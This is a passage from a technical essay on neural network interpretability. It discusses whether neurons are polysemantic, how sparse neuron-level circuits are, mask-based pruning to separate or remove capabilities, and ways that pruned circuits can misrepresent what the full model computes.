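So far we have assumed point 1. Most interpretability researchers did too until 2026, largely because they had seen some neurons respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are what we would expect to see if unrelated features shared neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the best-known examples had other explanations. Cammarata had helped find some of those examples at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

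The examples come from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects a V shape cats and cars share. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

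The last layer of InceptionV1 was even harder to interpret, and almost none of its neurons were easy to explain. Cammarata attributes this to faults in the architecture and to weak tools. In a network with the same size and training data but with architectural improvements that later became standard, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser features, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind, but they did not combine unrelated features.

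This last result is the most direct challenge to point 1. The pentagon example assumes that the network must represent all five features, but a network with too few neurons may represent fewer.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Much of what still looks polysemantic seems to come from the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

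These figures differ greatly from those of 2023. A study by the AI company Anthropic scored the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools explain some of the difference, and the choice of what to count may also explain some. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

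Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when the prompt is a question about the author of the fourth Gospel.

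That neuron is easy to understand, since it has one effect that we can describe in a few words. It is also shared between two unrelated facts, so deleting it could weaken both. Similarly, if the cat and car neuron detects V shapes, and later neurons use V shapes to recognise both cats and cars, then the sharing that once looked accidental is real reuse, and changing the axes can't undo it. So even if Cammarata is right, point 5 may still be true for a different reason.

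The residual stream also makes it hard to drop point 1 altogether. Each neuron in an MLP block writes to the stream along a fixed direction. The block usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at most a quarter of them can write at right angles to one another. Their outputs therefore have to overlap in the stream, even if each neuron has one clear function.

### How few neurons a task needs

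If neurons are good units, a task should depend on a fairly small number of them. Earlier experiments suggested otherwise, since circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of sparse-autoencoder directions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced much of the difference to where the earlier experiments had measured.

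The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored each neuron's influence on that preference using 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs in the two usual ways, by keeping only the circuit and by removing only the circuit.

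Previous work had measured an MLP block's output after it was mixed into the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, just before that mixing, and could use circuits about 100 times smaller. With a more accurate way of scoring influence, about 200 neurons were enough for a near-perfect result on both tests, which made neuron circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. The hundredfold difference also fits the point about the residual stream, because the same block looks dense only after its output is mixed into the stream.

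They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the group for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron in another group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

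This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can control particular steps in a computation. But showing that two capabilities are separable requires a further test. Ablating the 200 agreement neurons removes the preference for the right verb, and we would need to know how it affects other capabilities, such as arithmetic or French. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task. A capability as broad as writing Python presumably needs many more neurons, and Arora and colleagues say that even their fuller circuits contain too many for a person to interpret easily.

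### The pruning figures and the critics

The strongest pruning result in the dispute comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, November 2026). The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

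Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. A judge model given the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

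The 92.2% figure means that each token needs few neurons. It is not a compression result, because the experimenters chose the weakest activations afresh for every token, and a neuron they ablated on one token could be among the strongest on the next. We therefore couldn't expect the same loss after deleting 92.2% of the neurons from the network. The result also leaves open whether tokens of Python and tokens of French need different neurons.

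The group inneratom-ai, which posts on the forum LessWrong, objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that the result came from one model. They measured how many neurons each token needed in 23 models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons each token needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number each token needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other non-mixture-of-experts families they tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

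They also recalculated Goodfire's figure. The Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%.

The recount is a fair correction, but the rising numbers are weaker evidence against Goodfire than they seem. For entanglement, the share of neurons each token needs matters more than the number. If two tokens each needed a random 21.5% of a network's neurons, about a fifth of the neurons needed for one would also be needed for the other, whatever the network's size. By that measure, larger models should be somewhat easier to cut. The neurons needed for real tokens aren't random, though, and related tokens probably share many more. The rising numbers are more of a problem for people who want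 to interpret the network, who would have to make sense of 286,000 neurons per token.

The group also found a reason to doubt measurements on mixture-of-experts models. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually selective when the group examined only the tokens that the router had sent to those neurons' expert. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Some of the apparent selectivity therefore comes from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

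In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results are based on. A neuron may appear to have only one function because the test passages exercise only one. The same difficulty arose in defining a capability. It is a serious gap for safety because the behaviour that developers most want to remove may appear only on unusual inputs. testingthewaters proposes testing with patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving.

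Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure can be true even if most neurons have one job, since a list of those jobs would fall far short of explaining how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

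### What is left of the argument

The strong version of the argument, that superposition makes capabilities inseparable, fails even in the networks that suit it best. In the pentagon we can remove one of five overlapping features cleanly, and in the pairwise-AND network we can remove one calculation by deleting whole neurons, with a modest loss of performance.

A weaker version of the argument survives. Removing a neuron will often affect several capabilities, either because unrelated features overlap or because the capabilities reuse the same features. The damage grows with the number of features that the unwanted capability needs, and it is likely to be worst for broad capabilities that have much in common. This version holds whoever is right about polysemantic neurons. If Cammarata is right, there is less accidental overlap and the neurons to remove will be easier to find, but capabilities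 will still reuse features even if we choose better directions.

The weaker version also does not predict how much damage a particular cut will do. A model might use mostly the same neurons to write Python and French, or mostly different ones. Finding out requires removing as much of the model as possible while one capability still works, keeping the remaining weights fixed, and then measuring the other capability.

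## Compression with the weights frozen

Researchers can learn a mask to find a small part of a network that still performs a task. Csordás and colleagues developed an early version of this method in 2020, and most later versions resemble it.

### How to learn a mask

The optimizer adjusts only the mask, in four steps:

1. Give every weight a score l, called a logit. The chance of keeping the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−l)). All logits start at a value that makes this chance 90%.
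2. Draw a random keep-or-delete choice for each weight, set the deleted weights to zero, and run the network on examples of one task.
3. Add the loss on those examples to a penalty that rises with the logits, and adjust the logits to lower the total. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times.
4. Keep every weight whose chance of staying is above one half, and delete the rest.

The mask has to keep or remove each weight entirely, because a mask that could multiply a weight by 0.3 might turn the network into a different one. These all-or-nothing choices have no useful gradient, since a tiny change in a logit usually doesn't change the choice. The optimizer therefore uses the gradient of a smooth approximation.

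In the two-neuron network, such a search can find a mask that keeps only the four weights needed to report a. These are the two that lead from a and the two that lead into the first output. Both neurons then equal a, and the first output adds half of each. If we instead delete these four weights and keep the other four, the network still reports b perfectly and its first output is always zero. A choice of weights therefore separates the two capabilities completely, although no choice of neurons could.

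If the penalty is too large, the mask can drop weights the capability needs, and if it is too small, the mask can keep weights the capability doesn't need. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, and the penalty is p for each weight kept. The four-weight mask for a has a total loss of 4p. Keeping only one neuron's pair of weights gives an output of a/2 and a total loss of 1/4 + 2p, which is lower once p exceeds 1/8. With no penalty, a mask that keeps all eight weights is as good as the four-weight mask, so the masks for a and b might be identical and the two capabilities would seem to share all their weights. To avoid both errors, Csordás and colleagues first trained a mask on the network's full task. They raised the penalty until performance began to fall, then lowered it until the mask kept, for example, 95% of the original performance.

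Inverting a mask means deleting the weights it contains and keeping all the others. If the mask contains all the weights that only task A needs, and none that task B needs, the network with the inverted mask should fail at A and succeed at B.

Researchers commonly measure the overlap between two masks in two ways. Intersection over union divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum divides the number in both by the number in the smaller mask. If one task uses 100 weights and another uses those 100 plus 280 more, intersection over union is 0.26 and intersection over minimum is 1.

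Csordás and colleagues also checked that the search was reliable. When they trained two masks for the same task in a small image classifier, their intersection over union averaged 93%. They also edited a network so that two tasks had to use the same hidden layers, and the search correctly found almost complete sharing in those layers.

### Specialisation without reuse

Their main experiments used arithmetic. One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer, with an extra input to select the operation. Another learned to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They built both networks in a feedforward version, in which data passes through the layers once, and a recurrent version, which works over several steps and carries a memory from one to the next. The table gives the accuracy after they deleted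 all the weights in one mask. Guessing would score about 1%.

| Weights deleted | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| those for a + b | a + b 20%, c + d 94% | a + b 2%, c + d 100% |
| those for c + d | a + b 92%, c + d 21% | a + b 99%, c + d 2% |
| those for addition | addition 13%, multiplication 69% | addition 2%, multiplication 6% |
| those for multiplication | addition 20%, multiplication 17% | addition 1%, multiplication 2% |

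Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if the multiplication mask had contained every weight in the addition mask, their intersection over union would have been only about 26%, so a low figure is partly due to the difference in size. The two masks overlapped most in the layers nearest the inputs and outputs, which both operations have to use.

Inverting the mask for one operation also deletes every weight it shares with the other, which can make the two look entangled, as in the lower half of the table. When the original addition mask was used to keep only the addition weights, both versions of the network still added perfectly and got at most 3% of multiplications right. The multiplication mask isolated multiplication equally well. The separability test allows any cut, so by that test addition and multiplication are separable in both directions. But these cuts delete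 everything except the chosen operation, so they don't help an engineer who wants to remove one ability from a language model and keep thousands of others.

The weights for the two sums were much more separate, although both sums are the same operation on the same range of numbers. The feedforward network received only one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums, but it learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks use different weights for different functions but do not reuse weights when the same function is needed in two places. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they were similar.

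They suggest that routing is the obstacle to using one adder for both sums. The network would have to deliver both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format, but an ordinary layer uses the same weights to move data and to transform it. The result is the kind of duplication that Kumar and colleagues later called fracture.

"Twice" may be an underestimate. In a further test, Csordás and colleagues deleted one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers complete. The network then scored around 90% on both sums. It seems to have contained several routes to the same answer, only one of which the mask had picked out, though the researchers could not fully explain the result. Deleting the weights a mask picks out may therefore fail to remove a capability, because a spare route may take over.

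The same method can show where a capability's boundaries are. One network learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The experimenters trained a mask on a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself, although other verbs appeared in combinations. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the masked network did badly on combinations missing from that set. The network had evidently learned separate weights for particular combinations, even though a single rule covers all these commands.

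Their experiments on image classifiers came closest to the removal engineers want. They trained masks on nine of ten classes and measured accuracy on the tenth. It fell by 40 to 60% in a small network and by up to almost 100% in a much deeper one, with only small losses on the other classes. With the weights for aeroplanes removed, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

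### Looking for the parts of one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, asked whether a network that learns a single task divides it into sub-rules. In one task, the network is given four pictures of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the odd one out. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn to recognize the whole arrangement.

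After training, Lepori and colleagues froze the network and learned a mask for each sub-rule. They tested each mask on puzzles in which the odd picture broke only one sub-rule. If the network checks the sub-rules separately, the "inside" mask should do well when the odd picture breaks "inside" and badly when it breaks "touching". Deleting that mask's weights from the network should have the opposite effect. They ran the same test with the number of shapes as a third sub-rule. They also ran it on grammar in a small language model, where the sub-rules were whether the subject was singular and whether the verb was singular.

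The masks did better on their own sub-rule in all 16 combinations of network, task and sub-rule. Deleting them caused statistically clear selective damage in only 8. In some networks, only one of the two sub-rules could be removed selectively. Pretraining the language model on ordinary text made the results more consistent, but pretraining the image networks made no obvious difference.

As a control, they repeated everything on untrained networks with random weights. The search still found masks that performed one sub-rule and not the other, so a good mask alone is poor evidence about what training produced. However, deleting the weights in these masks either reduced the network to guessing or often did more harm to the other sub-rule. The deletion test is therefore more informative. On that test, three of the six results for the main image network were no different from those for random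 networks, including both halves of the inside-and-touching task.

The control is also somewhat lenient. For each trained network and sub-rule, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one that did the most selective damage on validation examples. They measured the final result on other examples, so this is a reasonable way to test whether any separating cut exists. But they reused the settings chosen for the trained networks on the random ones, which might have looked more modular if the researchers had searched for their best settings too.

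These two lines of work conflict less than *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) suggests when it describes them as mixed evidence on modularity. A network can have separate parts for "inside" and "touching" and still learn each one again in every place it is used. Lepori and colleagues also had to name the sub-rules in advance, so when they found no separate part for a sub-rule, the network may have divided the task in a way they had not considered.

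### Cutting abilities out of language models

These networks were all small. An early attempt on larger ones was an informal experiment, posted on a forum in 2023, that tried to separate the ability to process code from the ability to process other text in language models of up to 6.7 billion weights. The experimenter compared how strongly each neuron responded to code and to general text, deleted the neurons most specific to code, and repeated this until little was left. The best results reached about 65 to 75% "separability".

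The 75% figure comes from plotting accuracy on code against accuracy on general text as the pruning proceeds, and measuring the area under the curve. It is not the share of the model's coding ability that could be removed without side effects. The score is 0% if the two accuracies fall at the same rate, and 100% if one falls to zero before the other changes. For example, a model would score 70% if it steadily lost 30% of its accuracy on general text while losing all of its accuracy on code, which is a large side effect. The general collection also contained some code, however, so the true separation may have been better. Python was much harder to separate from other code, with scores under 10% in the smallest models and 25 to 35% in the larger ones.

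More recent work has damaged one capability with much less effect on others. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. For each of English, Spanish, Chinese and code, they set to zero the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on that kind of text. In the largest model, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 more than removing random neurons did, so the model gave the right token a probability thousands of times lower. The loss on English rose by only 0.013.

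Code was less isolated than these figures suggest. Removing the code neurons also lowered the models' scores on school mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points compared with random removal. The mathematics test had only 150 questions, but the effect appeared in all three models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off as few as five attention heads can reduce a capability such as mathematics or coding by up to 60% with little effect on unrelated tasks. Related tasks are a harder test of isolation, and mathematics seems to be related to code.

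The same selection method failed on academic subjects. Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons for quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Removing them did at most 2.4 times as much damage to the intended subject as to the others, on average, while the ratio for languages and code was at least 37. The sets of neurons for different subjects hardly overlapped, with an intersection over union below 0.02, but this is partly a result of the method. It ranks neurons by the share of their activity that belongs to one subject, and a neuron with a large share for biomedicine has less left for history. The sets would therefore overlap little even if no neuron were important to its subject.

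*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks that use the same network in the human brain used overlapping neurons in the models, while tasks that use different brain networks used distinct neurons. This is evidence of organisation, but distinct neurons don't guarantee that removing one ability will spare another.

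Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, in which Chinese and code have their own tokens while biology and physics questions use much the same English. That may be right, but their search only compared levels of activity. It did not optimize a mask to damage one subject and spare the others, and searches that do so have separated much more finely divided capabilities.

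### The same fact in different places

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, trained each mask for one fact in one question format. A model might have to name the capital of France in answer to an open question, pick it from a list, or judge whether a statement about it is true. Each mask covered neurons and attention heads. The loss rewarded a mask for ruining the fact in its own format, for leaving that fact intact in other formats and other facts intact in the same format, and for carrying enough information to restore the answer when the prompt no longer named the country.

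In a model with seven billion weights, deleting a mask's components reduced accuracy on facts about official languages by 29 to 89% in the intended format. Accuracy on everything else tested fell by no more than 8%. Four models, the largest with 27 billion weights, gave similar results. This resembles the network that learned addition twice, although here the duplication depends on how the question is asked.

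However, the second part of the loss steers the search away from shared components. Finding separate components for each format therefore rules out a store of facts that all formats use in exactly the same way, but a model could still have a shared store as well as format-specific components. Elhelo and colleagues also found that the deletions left much of the knowledge in place. In one set of tests, deleting the components for a format reduced accuracy by 20 to 72% when the model answered immediately, but only by 12 to 30% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Testing only immediate answers would therefore overestimate how much the model had lost.

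### Keeping one speciality

Pruning can also start from the capability to be kept. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted small models for specific needs, such as answering medical questions in Chinese. They collected documents for the language, the subject and the type of task, and measured how much removing each neuron changed its layer's output on those documents. They then deleted the neurons that mattered little for any of the three. They did no further training, unlike Michaud and colleagues, who train their narrow models again after pruning.

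Removing a quarter of an eight-billion-weight model lowered its average score in its speciality, tests in German, Chinese and Thai, from 46.7 to 38.9, or 83% of the original. It kept 80% of its general ability, measured in English. Pruning 45% of the model, which also involved deleting whole layers, left it with 85% of its original score on a set of specialist tests and 77% on a broad exam.

Zhao and colleagues count the surviving general ability as an advantage, and it is one for their users, but it is hard to interpret as evidence on entanglement. The pruned models are only slightly more specialised than the originals, and the deleted neurons may have contributed little to any capability. It would help to delete the neurons that matter most for Chinese medicine and measure how well the model still handles German law, but the study does not include this test.

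### What a search can establish

If a search finds a mask under which the network still adds without retraining, the remaining weights are sufficient for addition on the tested inputs. The full network may rely on different weights, since it may have more than one way to add, and the search may even have created a function that the trained network never performed. If the same mask also ruins multiplication, this proves that the two abilities are separable in one direction. Addition can survive without multiplication, and later failed searches cannot overturn that result.

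A failed search proves much less than a successful one. When Zhao and colleagues pruned a quarter of the same model with an earlier method, LLM-Pruner, also without retraining, the score on the German, Chinese and Thai tests fell to 15.5, compared with 38.9 under the later method. Someone who had tried only the earlier method might have concluded that these abilities needed almost the whole network. Even a complete search covers only one kind of component. In the two-neuron network, for example, the capabilities could be separated by removing weights but not by removing whole neurons. So when a search finds no separating cut, we can conclude only that this method found none among the components it searched.

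## When a mask finds something the network does not do

A learned mask is easiest to trust when the part of the network it keeps is small enough for a person to read. The best examples so far come from transformers with very few connections.

### Circuits from networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many others.

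Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they learned a mask over nodes. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it. They held deleted nodes at their average activation over the training text. They wanted the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. For each combination of model and task, they ran 256 searches with different settings.

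Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

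Gao and colleagues then tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they deleted only a circuit's nodes, performance on its task collapsed. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), therefore calls the connections in the quotation-mark circuit both sufficient and necessary.

The most convincing evidence comes from testing a prediction about a different circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long enough nested list should make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tried this on the unpruned model and it made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. If the circuit were an artifact of the search,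 it would be unlikely to share the full model's weaknesses.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's choice of mark as expected, but they call these results preliminary.

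They also concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing and do poorly on both of its requirements. The first is that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average, without affecting performance on the task. The second is that two values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable.

### Good subnetworks in untrained networks

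Lepori and colleagues found working masks even in untrained networks, and the same can happen on a much harder task. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues took an image classifier with random weights and learned a mask that kept 30% of them. This subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and classified 73.3% of test photographs correctly, the same as a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million. The random network could not recognise anything before the search, so the subnetwork's ability came from choosing which weights to keep.

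Their explanation is based on the number of possible subnetworks. If a randomly chosen subnetwork has a tiny probability q of performing well, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. S is largest when half the weights are kept. With 20 weights, for example, there are 184,756 ways to keep ten but only 190 ways to keep two. Accuracy was likewise best when 30 to 70% of the weights remained and poor near either extreme.

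*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in translation. A transformer that kept half of its random weights reached 85% of a trained model's score on a small test and 63% on a larger one. These figures rose to 98% and 92% with a transformer twice as wide that used word representations from a trained model.

Random subnetworks do badly when few weights remain, so these results don't directly discredit a circuit of 12 nodes. But even a search for very small circuits has many candidates, since there are about 10^87 ways to pick 30 nodes out of 10,000. A trained network is also a much better source of parts than a random one, because it already has useful features that a mask can recombine.

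### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026 another researcher repeated the work on sparse transformers, using models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. The researcher then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models did.

One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo went home" with "he" or "she", depending on the name. A circuit of about ten nodes could do this. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern no model would learn from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate.

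The model had already learned which names are male and which are female, so the search probably only had to find a mask that connected that information to two arbitrary words. The nonsense task also needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. But a 30-node circuit is still small, and a reader couldn't tell from its size or accuracy that the full model never does this task.

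The circuit for the real task was misleading too. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned model kept this head but none of the nodes that control where it attends, so it gave every token equal attention. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names, so an average over the whole sentence contained little besides the name's activations. Pruning had replaced a crucial step of the original computation with a shortcut that the full model didn't use.

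Pruning changed what some nodes did. In a circuit for a harder pronoun task, one node responded to male names in the full model. After pruning, it responded to female names instead, with the opposite sign. In a circuit for punctuation, another node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. Someone who labelled these nodes from the pruned model would be wrong about what they do in the full model.

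These examples also show why testing for sufficiency and necessity is not enough. A node can pass both tests because it is essential to the full model for one reason and useful in the circuit for another, and the explanation of the circuit would still be wrong.

The harder pronoun task used prompts such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a model could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule.

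The researcher pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names had the same gender, which is what the second rule would produce. The full model may contain the second rule as a minor influence, but that rule can't explain the 81%. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that handled same-gender prompts well, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

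The researcher set deleted nodes to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues' original experiments used averages. The researcher later suggested that averages might have given more faithful circuits, in exchange for about 100 nodes on the simple pronoun task. The results are therefore strong evidence against judging circuits only by their size and loss, but weaker evidence against the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues describe. They provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea.

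### Amplification and cancellation

Part of the explanation is normalization, a step in which a transformer rescales the residual stream before passing it to a layer. A common version divides every number in the stream by the stream's root mean square, so the result always has the same overall size.

Suppose the stream contains only two numbers. The first carries the answer, either 3 or −3, and is the sum of 100 equal contributions of 0.03 or −0.03. The second is always 4. The root mean square is 3.54, and dividing by it gives the next layer an answer of 0.85 or −0.85. If pruning removes 99 of the 100 contributions and whatever produces the 4, the answer shrinks to 0.03 or −0.03, but the root mean square shrinks to 0.021. The next layer then receives 1.41 or −1.41, which is a stronger signal than in the full network even though only 1% of the evidence remains.

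In the replication, pruning did shrink the residual stream in this way. When the researcher fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the example above, a fixed divisor would reduce the signal to less than 0.01. Fixing the divisors only partly solved the problem, because circuits from a larger model then did better on same-gender names but circuits from a smaller model did worse.

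Replacing deleted activations with averages also helps in the example, because the 4 stays and the signal is only about 0.01. However, Gao and colleagues fitted a new scale and offset to each pruned model's final outputs, which can also amplify a faint signal. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

Cancellation can also make a circuit look better than it is. A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how. It uses XOR, an operation that gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, combines six parts by XOR:

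| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x2 |
| 2 | x1 |
| 3 | x1 |
| 4 | x1 XOR x2 |
| 5 | x1 XOR x2 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is x2. Deleting parts 2 to 6 together doesn't change the output, so part 1 looks like the whole circuit. But deleting part 2 alone makes the output wrong whenever x1 is 1. The experiment missed this effect because it removed part 3 at the same time.

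In a large network, a search can pick thousands of parts to delete whose effects cancel on the task's inputs, but not necessarily on any others. A better test deletes only some of the parts outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary (an optimizer that looks for the most damaging selection). If those parts are irrelevant, every selection should be harmless. Some researchers also use this idea to train decompositions of a network's weights. They make the adversary choose one selection for a whole batch of inputs, because with complete freedom it could unfairly exploit random noise on each input.

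In the XOR network only part 6 passes this test, and the circuit grows from one part to five. Both answers are valid. Someone who wants the smallest network that returns x2 needs only one part, but a description of how this network produces x2 has to include the parts that cancel.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Parts 2 and 4 of the same network also form a working circuit, because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) is x2. Removing either part breaks this circuit, and it shares no parts with the circuit made of part 1 alone. The network has five such circuits, from which nothing more can be removed. A search that deletes one part at a time can also stop too early. With parts 1, 2 and 3 left, deleting any one of them gives wrong answers, although deleting parts 2 and 3 together would be harmless.

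In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They tested every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to explain each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched its neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

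Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a superfluous connection, so the total overstates the disagreement. But many of the explanations describe different algorithms, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't single one out. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks together, but the experiment is far too small to show whether the same holds for them.

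Finding different circuits for the same task may be less of a problem in larger models than it seems. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used common tokens for some circuit searches and rare tokens for others, and repeated each search three times.

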